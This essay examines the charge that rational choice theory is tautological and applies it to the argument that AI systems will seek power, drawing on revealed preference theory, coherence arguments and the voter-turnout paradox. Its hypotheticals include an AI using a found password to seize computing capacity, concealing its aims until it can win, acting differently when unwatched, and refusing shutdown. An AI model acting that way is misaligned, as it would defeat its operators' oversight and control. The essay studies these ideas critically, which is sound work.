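# The tautology charge against rational choice theory, and what it implies for claims that AI systems will seek power

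## What is the tautology charge, and how does it reach claims about AI?

Rational choice theory is a family of models, used mostly in economics and political science, that explain what people do by supposing that they have preferences and choose the available option they most prefer. The tautology charge is the long-standing complaint that such explanations are empty, because a theorist can infer the preferences from the behaviour afterwards and so find a preference to suit whatever people do. Critics can make a similar complaint about the claim, made by many AI safety researchers, that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. If a system takes resources, its behaviour fits the claim, but if it leaves them alone, a defender can still reply that it is waiting for a better moment.

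A simple example shows the economic version of the charge. A man gives away his savings, and a theorist explains that he preferred giving the money away to keeping it, but had he kept it, the theorist would have explained that he preferred that. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but a theorist prepared to give either one could not have predicted what the man would do.

### Preferences, utility and choice

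The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a particular person's comparison, such as ranking X above Y. A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If someone prefers giving to keeping, the theorist can assign 1 to giving and 0 to keeping, or equally 7 and 3, because only the order matters. The numbers need not measure pleasure or self-interest. Utility maximisation means choosing the option with the highest number. When the results of a choice are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because the theorist calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. To rationalise behaviour is to find a utility function under which it counts as maximising.

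Earlier economists had used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure it, and economists came to use utility only to rank options. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Samuelson (1938) pointed out that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, it could explain behaviour only in a circular sense. He proposed to begin from choices. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Economists call this method revealed preference. Most economists never accepted Samuelson's stricter idea that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice, but they still use the method to infer people's rankings and to test whether their choices are consistent enough to come from a ranking.

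The suspicion of circularity persisted after the reform. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson wrote in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that utility is "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity", because economists say that people want to buy things for their utility, then cite the wanting as evidence that the things have utility. Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), used the phrase "definitional egoism" for the related habit of counting whatever a person pursues as that person's own interest. Under that definition, people need only be consistent to count as self-interested.

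How far these criticisms apply depends on how much the theorist assumes about people's goals. On a thin account of rationality, people pursue some goals consistently, whatever the goals are. On a thick account, the theorist also names the goals, such as income or re-election. The man who gives away his savings is a counterexample to the thick claim that people always try to increase their wealth, but his behavior is compatible with the thin account. The thick account therefore has more empirical content, meaning that it rules out more possible observations.

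### Three complaints under one name

Critics who call rational choice theory a tautology may be making any of three complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Critics who call rational choice theory a tautology may mean that it is true by definition, as "bachelors are unmarried" is. If "he prefers giving" means only "he chooses giving", then "he chose what he preferred" is true in the same way and explains nothing. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether preference means only that. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) contrasts behaviourism, the view that preferences are constructs for redescribing what people do, with mentalism, the view that preferences are real things that nobody observes directly, like electrons. The paper defends mentalism, and there are good arguments for it. People have preferences between things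 they will never get to choose between, such as lottery prizes. A man can also sign away his savings because he misread the form, while preferring all along to keep them. If that can happen, "he chose what he preferred" is sometimes false, and so it is not a tautology.

A statement can pass that test and still be unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could contradict it. "Somewhere in the universe there is a lump of gold heavier than the Earth" is not true by definition and may well be false, but nobody could search the whole universe to refute it. The explanation of the gift is also unfalsifiable if the gift is the only evidence of what the man preferred. Cowen (2001), in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?*, judged that much of textbook consumer theory is like this. When people know exactly what each option will bring, he wrote, "virtually nothing could refute" the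 hypothesis that their behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose a shopper picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, which no single ranking allows. The theorist can keep the hypothesis by saying that her tastes changed along the way. Cowen calls this a "tautology", although his point is about whether evidence could refute the theory, not whether it is true by definition. The usual remedy is independent specification, which means establishing the preferences from evidence other than the behaviour to be explained, such as a letter in which the man set out his intentions a year before the gift.

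The remaining complaint concerns theories that observation can refute but whose defenders always rescue them. Expected utility theory is a good test because it has empirical content. One of its assumptions, the independence axiom, implies that an extra 1 per cent chance of a prize is worth the same whatever chance one already has. If the prize has a utility of 1 and no prize has a utility of 0, moving from no chance to a 1 per cent chance adds 0.01 to expected utility, and so does moving from 90 to 91 per cent. Many people value the first move much more highly, which may be part of why they buy lottery tickets.

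Cowen describes how a defender could save the axiom by counting the hope that a ticket-holder enjoys while waiting for the draw as part of the outcome, along with the prize. The two moves then involve different outcomes, which the person may value differently, so the axiom survives. The same device would save it from any other behaviour. Economists mostly decline to use it, because if an outcome changes whenever its probability changes, nobody can define the two separately and the theory becomes unworkable. According to Cowen, they accept that experiments have gone against the axiom, and keep the theory for purposes where its failures do little harm. So theorists don't always rescue a theory when they could, and a critic who complains of rescue has to show what they did over a series of cases.

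Some ways of rescuing rational choice theory from apparent counterexamples are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example, adapted from Sen, of a dinner guest who takes nothing when the basket holds only one apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. No fixed strict ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but a ranking that includes "taking the last piece of fruit" does. This explanation is intuitive, and it makes a testable prediction that she will leave the last slice of cake too. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued in the 1990s that political scientists had been much less careful. Their best-known case was voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet people vote anyway, and theorists had reconciled this with the theory by adding a "duty term", D, for the satisfaction of voting itself.

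### From people's preferences to the goals of AI systems

The claim about AI depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to keep themselves running, protect their current goals from change, and gather resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) generalised his argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. It paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In the standard example, a machine that wants only to make paperclips has no interest in survival for its own sake, but it expects there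 to be fewer paperclips if somebody destroys it.

Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many if not all of the proposed instrumental goals fall under power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Staying in operation, holding resources and having information all add to that ability.

Suppose that an AI system working on a company's servers finds a password that would give it far more computing capacity. If it uses the password, it has done what the thesis led people to expect. If it reports the password and goes back to work, it has shown restraint by declining power it could have had. A defender of the thesis can still say that the system is waiting, because taking power too early would lead the operators to shut it down, so a system that wanted power would behave well until it could win. The defender can explain either outcome,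 much as the theorist did with the savings. The comparison is an inference from the similar structure of the two arguments; neither Omohundro nor Bostrom rests the thesis on it.

The reply that an AI system may be waiting to seek power has some merit. Thorstad (2026), who criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by announcing the plan. People can hide their aims too. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter that discusses Sen's criticism of revealed preference, describes a person who prefers to conceal his true preferences and makes his visible choices to serve covert ends. The possibility of concealment makes good behaviour weak evidence that a system has no hidden goal, but it does not support the claim that such a goal exists.

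The theorist explaining the man's savings fills in what he wanted, whereas the defender of the thesis already holds that the system wants power, at least as a means, and fills in what it believes about its chances. The reply that the system is waiting is therefore more open to the complaint about rescue than to the complaint about definition. Whether the rescue is acceptable depends on whether the defender will say what the system is waiting for.

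### Three claims about an AI system

Arguments about power-seeking often move between three claims that need different evidence: that an observer can describe an AI system as maximising something, that power would be useful for most goals the system might have, and that this particular system will seek power.

It is easy to describe a thing as a maximiser. In his 1970 Nobel lecture in economics, Samuelson observed that a ball rolls down an inclined plane "as if to minimize the integral of action", a quantity that physicists calculate along the ball's path. The ball has no desires, but the description is useful because physicists choose the quantity beforehand and use it to predict the ball's path. An observer who picked a new quantity after every roll could describe any motion this way but could not predict where the ball would go next. The same applies to describing an AI system as a maximiser,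 and several proofs about rationalising behaviour make this point precise.

The claim that power is useful is about goals and circumstances, so one can examine it without observing any AI system. Tarsney imagines an agent with a randomly drawn utility function and asks whether more power would usually serve it better. He assumes that a single utility function over final outcomes governs all of the agent's choices, which he calls a substantive assumption. A function that an observer made up to fit one act would not satisfy it. Some of power's usefulness may also come from how theorists define power, in which case the tautology charge would apply to that definition.

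Predicting that a given system will seek power requires more than showing that power would be useful to it. Money is useful for nearly everything people want, and it would have been useful to the man with the savings, but he gave it away. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

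Bostrom's definition combines the two claims. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad separates the claims into Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and Gallow makes much the same division. Gallow also finds the two claims confused in everyday talk. When people say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to get resources, they may mean that having resources would help it, or that trying to get them would be rational for it. The first claim is easier to defend, but worries about the system's behaviour depend on the second.

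Of the three claims, restraint puts only the prediction at risk, so that is the claim the reply about waiting protects. A system that reports the password can still be described as a maximiser that ranks reporting highest. It also hasn't shown that computing capacity would be useless to it, just as the donor didn't show that money was useless to him.

A prediction that AI systems will seek power should also specify how much power they will seek. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe is weakest on this point. The argument requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people pursue money in some form, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. A system that took a little extra computing time would fulfill a prediction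 of power-seeking on a small scale, but its operators still would not know whether it had any use for more.

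## Can every behaviour be described as maximising some utility?

Yes, if the observer may choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour. The observer can assign a utility of 1 to the whole course of events he saw and 0 to every other. Nothing else the person could have done would have scored higher, so the person chose the best available option. The man who gave away his savings maximised one such function, and he would have maximised another if he had kept them.

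Giving 1 to whatever the man did breaks no rules, because an outcome can be an entire history of the world and the observer can choose any numbers. But it doesn't help the observer predict what he will do next. Countless functions give 1 to what he did on Monday and differ about Tuesday, and the observer has no reason to prefer one of them until Tuesday is over. The problem remains even when the recorded choices are consistent. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, point out that if someone has chosen consistently from certain sets of options, an observer can infer nothing from that fact alone about her choice from a new set. The observer must also assume that her next choice will fit the same ranking as her earlier ones.

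### Utility functions over whole histories

AI researchers came to the same construction through coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent whose choices fit no expected utility function will end up worse off by its own standards. In an example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses at length, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started, $150 poorer. Yudkowsky expected any process strong enough to produce very capable agents to remove this kind of waste, so that people could not predict any incoherence in those agents' behaviour.

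In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah argued that even if very capable agents must look like expected utility maximisers, it does not follow that they single-mindedly pursue some goal, as a machine that wants only paperclips would. Suppose an observer knows an agent's entire policy, that is, which action it would take after any possible history. Shah defines a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent collects 1 at every step, and an agent that did anything else would collect less. Even a machine that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximiser, although people would have no reason to worry about its plans.

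Awarding a machine one point for each step on which it follows its policy makes that policy the highest-scoring one only if every policy runs for the same number of steps. Suppose a machine works from Monday to Thursday and switches itself off on Friday, as its operators asked. It collects five points. If it refused to switch off, it would lose Friday's point but could earn one on each later day by doing what its policy specifies for a machine that is still running, so by Sunday it would have six. The observer can repair the function by awarding no points after the first departure from the policy. Only the original function gives the machine a reason to stay on, although the observer wrote both to fit the same obedient behaviour.

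The mathematics behind coherence arguments still has value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if they satisfy certain axioms, most of which concern lotteries over outcomes. Someone who could offer an agent many such lotteries might find it violating the independence axiom, as experimenters have found people doing. Shah's observer, however, watches one state of the world follow another with certainty. There, he notes, the axioms require only transitivity, which means that an agent that ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. A ranking that puts the actual history first and ties everything else below it satisfies that requirement.

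Whether the round trip is a mistake depends on what counts as an outcome. If the agent's utility attaches to world-states, meaning snapshots of the universe at one instant, then paying $150 to get back to San Francisco is a mistake, since it could have stayed there for nothing. If its utility attaches to world-trajectories, meaning ways the universe could play out from beginning to end, then the agent may simply like making the round trip. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* draws this distinction and points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states. (A note added later at the top withdraws confidence in the two definitions, but not in the broad argument.) Some ordinary human goals are also about trajectories. Somebody may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and no single snapshot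 need contain the evidence that she succeeded. A rule confining utility to snapshots would therefore exclude some human ambitions along with Shah's artificial function.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research organisation AI Impacts, grants that a twitching agent might be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories. She replies that coherence depends on what the agent actually prefers, not on whether an observer can find a function that fits its behaviour. An agent that wants to be in San Francisco and to keep its money wastes $150 on the round trip, whatever function an observer could write down for it. This is right, but it means that behaviour alone does not settle whether an agent is coherent.

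The way developers train AI systems is a good reason to expect trained agents to care about results. Developers usually reward results, and a training process that penalises wasted money will tend to remove series of trades that lose money and end where they began. But this reason comes from facts about training, not from the theorems. Shah likewise disputed only the inference from an agent's intelligence to its having goals, and treated the likelihood that people will build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

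### What a stable ranking rules out

The theory begins to rule out some behaviour once the observer describes the options in advance and assumes that tastes don't change. For example, suppose a buyer has 10 to spend on apples and loaves. On Monday an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. On Friday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. She bought more of each good on the day it cost more, and spent the full 10 each time, although the other basket would have cost only 8.

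No stable utility function fits these purchases if she always prefers more of something to less. On Monday she could have bought 3 apples and 4 loaves for 10, which is Friday's basket plus an apple. She chose 4 apples and 2 loaves instead, so Monday's basket must rank at least as high as that alternative, and therefore higher than Friday's. On Friday she could have bought 4 apples and 3 loaves for 10, which is Monday's basket plus a loaf, so by the same reasoning Friday's basket must rank higher than Monday's. A utility function would have to give each basket a larger number than the other, which is impossible.

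This argument depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, a buyer could like every basket equally, and whatever she picked would maximise her utility because she would never pass up anything she liked more. An economist who allowed such indifference could describe any purchase as maximising utility.

Suppose instead that she buys 2 apples and 6 loaves on Monday and 6 apples and 2 loaves on Friday. Each basket again costs 10 on the day she buys it, but would have cost 14 on the other day. She never chose one basket when she could have afforded the other, so her choices don't conflict. One utility function that fits her choices gives each basket a utility equal to the lower of its Monday cost and its Friday cost. Both her baskets score 10. Any basket she could afford on either day cost 10 or less that day, so it cannot score more than 10, and she therefore maximised this utility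 both times.

Economists have turned this reasoning into general rules. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who chose A when she could have had B must not choose B on another occasion when she could have had A. The generalised axiom (GARP) extends the rule to chains. If she chose A over B, B over C and C over D, she must not then choose D when A would have cost her less. GARP also allows ties. Someone who has tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, when both cost the same on both days, breaks the weak axiom but not GARP, because she may like them equally.

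In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved which sets of purchases are consistent with maximising utility. In the version of his theorem given in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a set of purchases could have come from a buyer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict. This condition is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Some sets of purchases violate GARP, so the theorem answers the charge that any purchases at all could be described as maximising such a function.

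The theorem also lets an economist predict something about a future purchase. Suppose that on the following Monday apples and loaves both cost 1 and the consistent buyer has 8 to spend. If her ranking still holds, she will buy at least 2 apples. Suppose she bought only 1 apple and 7 loaves. That basket would have cost 9 on the first Monday, when she chose 2 apples and 6 loaves over it, so she prefers 2 apples and 6 loaves. But that preferred basket now costs exactly 8, so she could have bought it. The same argument from Friday's purchase shows that she won't buy more than 6 apples. The theory doesn't determine how many she will buy between 2 and 6.

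### How easy it is to pass

Passing such a test means little if almost anyone would pass it. Suppose prices stay the same and the buyer's budget rises from 10 to 20. If she spends the full 20, she couldn't have afforded that basket when she had 10, so her purchases can't conflict, however erratic her tastes. A conflict is possible only where budgets cross, so that each contains baskets the other does not. Data on real households often lack such crossings. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites other economists' warning that GARP may be a weak test of annual household data, because incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly steady.

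The economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding a test is by simulating shoppers who choose at random along each budget line and counting how many break the axiom. In the example above, a random shopper on Monday buys anything from 0 to 5 apples and spends the rest on loaves. Her basket can conflict with Friday's only if she could have afforded it on Friday, which requires at least 3⅓ apples, the last third of the line. Friday's basket must also fall in the matching third of its own line. The chance of both is one in nine, so eight out of nine random shoppers would look like maximisers.

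Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether generosity fits a utility function, using many more budgets. They recruited 176 students from economics courses and asked each to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. The number of tokens and the price of giving varied. In one decision a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on, and in another 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept and 1 point if passed on. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision picked at random. Most students made eight decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. Of simulated random choosers, 78.1 per cent broke the axioms with eight budgets and 94.7 per cent did with eleven.

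Of the 176 students, 18 broke at least one axiom. Andreoni and Miller measured how badly by calculating how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the conflicts. For most of the 18, an arbitrarily small change was enough. Only three needed a cut of more than 5 per cent, the experimenters' threshold, and the least consistent student needed 17 per cent.

Most students chose consistently, but their choices differed widely from one student to the next. Forty kept every token, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 maximised the total payoff by giving the tokens to whoever would get more out of them. The rest came close to one of these patterns. So the thick claim that people maximise their own money failed for most of the students, while nearly all of them made choices that some stable ranking of payoffs would explain. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences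 for Giving*, ran a similar experiment with choices on graphs and also found that standard demand theory accounted well for giving. Tastes ranged from perfectly selfish to concerned chiefly with whoever had least.

Andreoni and Miller also estimated utility functions from their students' choices and used them to predict other people's behaviour in other experiments, which the construction with 1 and 0 never allows. One of these was a prisoner's dilemma they had run years earlier, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. The functions implied that between 6.25 and 22.4 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and the actual figure was 20 per cent. The range is wide, and they did not offer the match as proof, but a prediction of 60 per cent would have counted against the functions.

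The last session included another kind of decision, and the theory fitted these choices less well. The experimenters fixed how the tokens were split, and each student chose how much a token was worth to both people, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight of the 34 students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the other person had more tokens, and so gave up money to narrow the gap. Four of the eight made choices that fitted a well-behaved ranking with some jealousy in it, but the other four did not.

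People sometimes fail these tests in other studies too. According to Andreoni and colleagues, 57 per cent of the subjects in one laboratory experiment with eight goods broke GARP, though few broke it severely. Second-graders choosing between crisps and boxes of juice did worse than sixth-graders, who did about as well as university students. Very drunk subjects did surprisingly well. Records of supermarket purchases often conflict with the weak axiom, although the conflicts cost the shoppers little.

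### Changed tastes and finer descriptions

A defender of maximisation can still explain away each of these failures, for example by suggesting that the buyer of apples and loaves had stopped liking apples by Friday. Such explanations are often true, and an experimenter can't rule them out. Andreoni and Miller made them less plausible by collecting all of a student's decisions in about an hour and in random order.

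The other way to treat apparently inconsistent choices as maximising utility is to describe the options more finely. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) gives the example of a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who doesn't know the weather sees him choose stew over salad and then salad over stew, which fits no strict ranking of the two dishes. If the options are stew in cold weather, stew in hot weather, salad in cold weather and salad in hot weather, his choices fit a strict ranking.

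An observer can always find some difference between two options or states that look the same. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, takes someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and notes that the Z in one comparison was never quite the Z in the other, since the time, the surroundings or the person's information had changed. If the two are labelled Z1 and Z2, the cycle disappears. The same thing happens to the agent on its round trip, even if utility attaches to states. By the time it gets back to San Francisco, it is older and has new memories, so its state is slightly different from when it left. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* concludes that, if such differences count, no series of choices could ever reveal incoherence.

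Amartya Sen used redescription for a different purpose. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains that Sen used the example of a guest who will not take the last piece of fruit to argue against the axioms as standards of rationality. The guest's choice depends on the menu, which violates the weak axiom, yet she has an intelligible reason for it. Sen distinguished culmination outcomes, such as having an apple, from comprehensive outcomes, which include how one came to have it. He maintained that the guest is still a maximiser, because "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering" behind her choice. This defence works only if something connects the orderings. If every menu can have its own ordering, any single choice from any menu will fit, as it did with the 1 and the 0. The guest's wish not to look greedy connects the orderings, since it applies to every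 menu.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a general limit on redescription, under which two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and climbing to staying at home. Maurice may say that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the Alps but not if he has turned down Rome. Under Broome's rule, this makes his preferences consistent only if it is rational to care about that difference.

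Broome's rule keeps the theory from becoming empty, but it also makes the theory less neutral about goals, since someone has to judge which concerns are reasonable. The rule is even less useful for predicting an AI system. No axiom prevents such a system from having a strong preference about the pattern of static on a television, and it would keep that preference even if philosophers agreed it was irrational.

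Choices can also look inconsistent because other people react to them. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a game in which one player has three strategies, a, b and c. When all three are available, he can work out that his opponent will give a reply under which strategy a has a payoff of 2, so he plays a. If b is removed, the opponent has reason to reply differently, even though the player was not going to choose b. Strategy a then has a payoff of 0 and c has a payoff of 1, so he plays c. He has switched from a to c, although both were available each time and his goals did not change. Game theorists therefore require players to rank outcomes consistently, but rarely require consistency in their choice of strategies. Similarly, an AI system that expects its operators to respond to what it does may act differently in two situations that look alike, without any change in its goals.

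### Whether anyone could refute the hypothesis

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that the logical form of the maximisation hypothesis, which states that all decision-makers maximise something, makes it impossible to refute. A critic who shows that a person is not maximising money, comfort or fame still has infinitely many other things to rule out. Nobody can verify the hypothesis either, because nobody can examine every decision-maker.

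Bruce Caldwell accepted the conclusion in a 1983 reply, but his reason was that the hypothesis does not specify what people maximise. He wrote that one might as well claim that people maximise "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. He added that a violation of the revealed preference axioms would not settle the matter, because the person's tastes or information might have changed.

Dasgupta and colleagues think that both economists gave bad reasons for a true conclusion. Their counterexample to Boland is the claim that every person brought up in a non-clinical environment was exposed in the first year of life to some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of twenty-five. This claim has the same "every" and "some" as Boland's hypothesis, yet any such person who has hair at thirty refutes it. They answer Caldwell by defining a maximiser, without mentioning what she maximises,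 as someone whose choices from every set of options agree with one complete ranking of all the options. Even if she ranks options by glitch, she fails the test if she picks A over B and later B over A. Because the definition requires the same ranking throughout, a change of taste between the two choices counts as a failure to maximise.

The hypothesis is not a tautology, because logic does not guarantee that anybody's choices will agree with a ranking. They nevertheless agree with Boland that observation cannot refute it, as the example of the stew and the salad illustrates. An observer who finds a conflict has tested both whether the person is a maximiser and whether she has described the options as the person sees them. She can blame her description, and because there are infinitely many alternatives, she can never show that all of them fail. She cannot confirm the hypothesis either, because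 choices that agree under her description may conflict under the one the person actually uses. They allow that an experimenter who controlled every conceivable feature of the situation, and knew it, could escape this problem, but they doubt that anyone could run such an experiment.

This is logically correct, but the same is true of other scientific theories. Dasgupta and colleagues present the problem as one case of the Duhem–Quine thesis, according to which scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions and can in principle save it by giving up one of those. A physicist whose falling ball lands late can blame the clock, but this doesn't make mechanics empty, because she can check the clock. A new description of someone's options should be checked in the same way. The observer of the man with the stew can look up past temperatures and watch what he eats on the next cold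 day. Someone who explains a student's conflicting gifts by the position of the sun can be tested if he says what the student would give at noon. If he won't say, he is protecting the hypothesis with an assumption for which he has no evidence.

Hodgson approaches the dispute differently, by separating payoffs from utility. A payoff is an explicit reward, such as a sum of money, whose worth the players and the experimenter all know. The claim that people maximise payoffs is false, and he cites many experiments against it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A payoff maximiser would accept the smallest positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. Players in many societies rarely behave this way.

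Hodgson thinks the claim that people maximise utility is different, because nobody can observe utility. He cites experiments in which people preferred a guaranteed $10 to a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, a gamble worth $20 on average. They did not maximise expected money, but a theorist can still say they maximised utility because they dislike long odds. Samuelson had already remarked of utility maximisation in 1937 that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result from such an assumption". Like Dasgupta and colleagues, Hodgson concludes that the claim is unfalsifiable but not a tautology.

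Andreoni and Miller's experiment supports the first half of this. At least 136 of the 176 students gave something away, so they were not maximising their own payoffs. The second half needs a qualification. The experiment could refute the claim that a student's choices fit a stable ranking of pairs of payoffs, one for each person, and for a few students it did. No experiment can refute the looser claim that their choices fit some ranking of options described in some way. Hodgson is right that economists sometimes credit the loose claim with the successes of the strict one. He makes the point against Gary Becker, who derived many predictions about family life and other matters from what he presented as the ordinary assumptions of rationality. Hodgson replies that every one of those predictions depended on assumptions Becker had added.

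### What has to stay fixed

The purchases of apples and loaves could conflict only because the example met four conditions, each of them necessary. The options were defined as baskets of food, regardless of the day or the weather. The buyer ranked the baskets the same way on Friday as on Monday. She preferred more to less, which ruled out indifference to everything. The two budget lines also crossed.

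Similar conditions apply to a theorem about AI agents. *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes an agent that moves through a series of states, each of which depends only on the previous state and the action the agent took there. Only the final state has value. If all final states were equally good, every way of acting would be optimal, just as every purchase is optimal for the indifferent shopper, so the agent must prefer some final states to others. The restriction to final states matters just as much. For example, a robot can reach a loading bay by either of two corridors, and there it puts a parcel on the northern or the southern lorry. If it always picks the northern lorry after using one corridor and the southern lorry after using the other, no function that ranks one final position of the parcel above the other can account for both choices. If the description of each state included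 the corridor the robot had used, the conflict would disappear, because the final positions could be ranked separately for each corridor.

The same holds for the AI system that finds a password to extra computing capacity. It might report one password and use another, even though the two cases involve the same work and the same potential gain in capacity. If an observer has said beforehand that only work and capacity matter to the system, no stable ranking of those outcomes explains what it did, unless it is indifferent between them. An observer who may add features afterwards can always find one that separates the cases, such as whether an operator was watching. That feature may well be the right one, since a system that hides its aims would care about being watched. But the observer has to name it before the system finds the next password, and predict what the system will do with that password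 if nobody is watching.

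## What did Green and Shapiro object to in political science, and how were they answered?

Political scientists spent much of the 1990s arguing about whether researchers in their field had named the relevant feature before seeing the behaviour. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro thought they had not. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) they reviewed work on voter turnout, collective action, legislatures and electoral competition in the United States, where the theory's reputation was strongest. They concluded that researchers had properly tested few of its hypotheses, and that the tests either went against the theory or confirmed things people already knew.

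### The charges

Much of the book is about theories built after the facts. Johnson's (1996) hostile review, *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, quotes the book's complaint that theorists "exploit the ambiguity in the meaning of rationality" to turn failures into successes. The thin account lets a theorist give people any goals, any attitude to risk and any information. If one set of assumptions fails, the theorist can try another, and Green and Shapiro could not see what behaviour every variant would fail to explain. Suppose one model assumes that legislators want re-election and predicts that they will side with their districts, while another assumes that they want promotion and predicts that they will side with their party's leaders. When districts and leaders disagree, one of the models will fit whichever side a legislator takes.

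Green and Shapiro also thought the tests were badly designed. Many models depend on things that nobody can observe directly, such as what a legislator privately expects her colleagues to do. When such a model gives the wrong answer, the researcher can't tell whether the model is wrong or his guess about her expectations is. Green and Shapiro also accused theorists of selecting favourable evidence and neglecting other explanations for it.

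Green and Shapiro wanted researchers to state a null hypothesis in advance, meaning a credible rival account that will stand if the theory fails. A model of voting is better tested against the assumption that people repeat whatever they did at the last election, because doing better than the assumption that they toss coins achieves little.

Green and Shapiro called their remaining charge arbitrary domain restriction. They objected when theorists gave up a subject because the theory had failed there, although nothing in the theory gave a reason to expect it to fail. They accepted that every theory applies to some things and not to others. They blamed all these faults on the ambition to find a universal theory of politics, and recommended more modest generalisations. They also accepted that the rational pursuit of individual advantage explains part of what happens in every area of politics.

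Most of these charges concern how theorists tried to rescue their theories from contrary evidence. Voter turnout is the case where critics also complained of tautology.

### Why anybody votes

The economist Anthony Downs raised the problem in 1957. *'Rational' Theories of Voter Turnout* (Geys, 2006) gives a voter's net reward as R = PB − C, where P is the probability that her vote changes the result, B is how much better off she expects to be if her candidate wins, and C is the cost of voting. She votes if R is greater than zero.

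Suppose that going to the polls costs a voter $5 in time and trouble. *Is it Rational to Vote?* (Dowding, 2005) reports that statistical forecasting models put P, the chance that her vote decides an American presidential election, at around one in ten million. Voting is then worthwhile only if B, the value to her of her preferred candidate winning, is more than $50 million. In a swing state in a close election, P may be as high as one in 1.5 million, but B must still exceed $7.5 million. If B is $10,000 and P is one in ten million, she spends $5 for an expected benefit of a tenth of a cent.

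Estimates of P vary enormously with their assumptions. Dowding cites a textbook figure of 0.00006, which would bring the required B down to about $83,000. That figure assumes that each voter has a probability of exactly 0.5 of choosing either candidate. If the probability of choosing one of them is 0.499 instead, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. With 100 million voters, that candidate expects to fall 100,000 votes short of half, while chance typically moves the total by only about 5,000 votes, so a tie would need a swing twenty times the usual size. Forecasting models give less extreme answers because they allow for uncertainty about how popular each candidate is.

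All of these figures imply that almost everyone should stay at home, yet in most national elections a large share of people vote. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting. Dowding quotes a suggestion that a more honest name would be "the false theory of voting". That name fits the original model, which made a testable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

Downs himself answered that people vote partly to keep democracy going, since it would collapse if nobody voted. But a single vote is no more likely to save democracy than to decide who wins, so the probability is still too small to explain why people vote.

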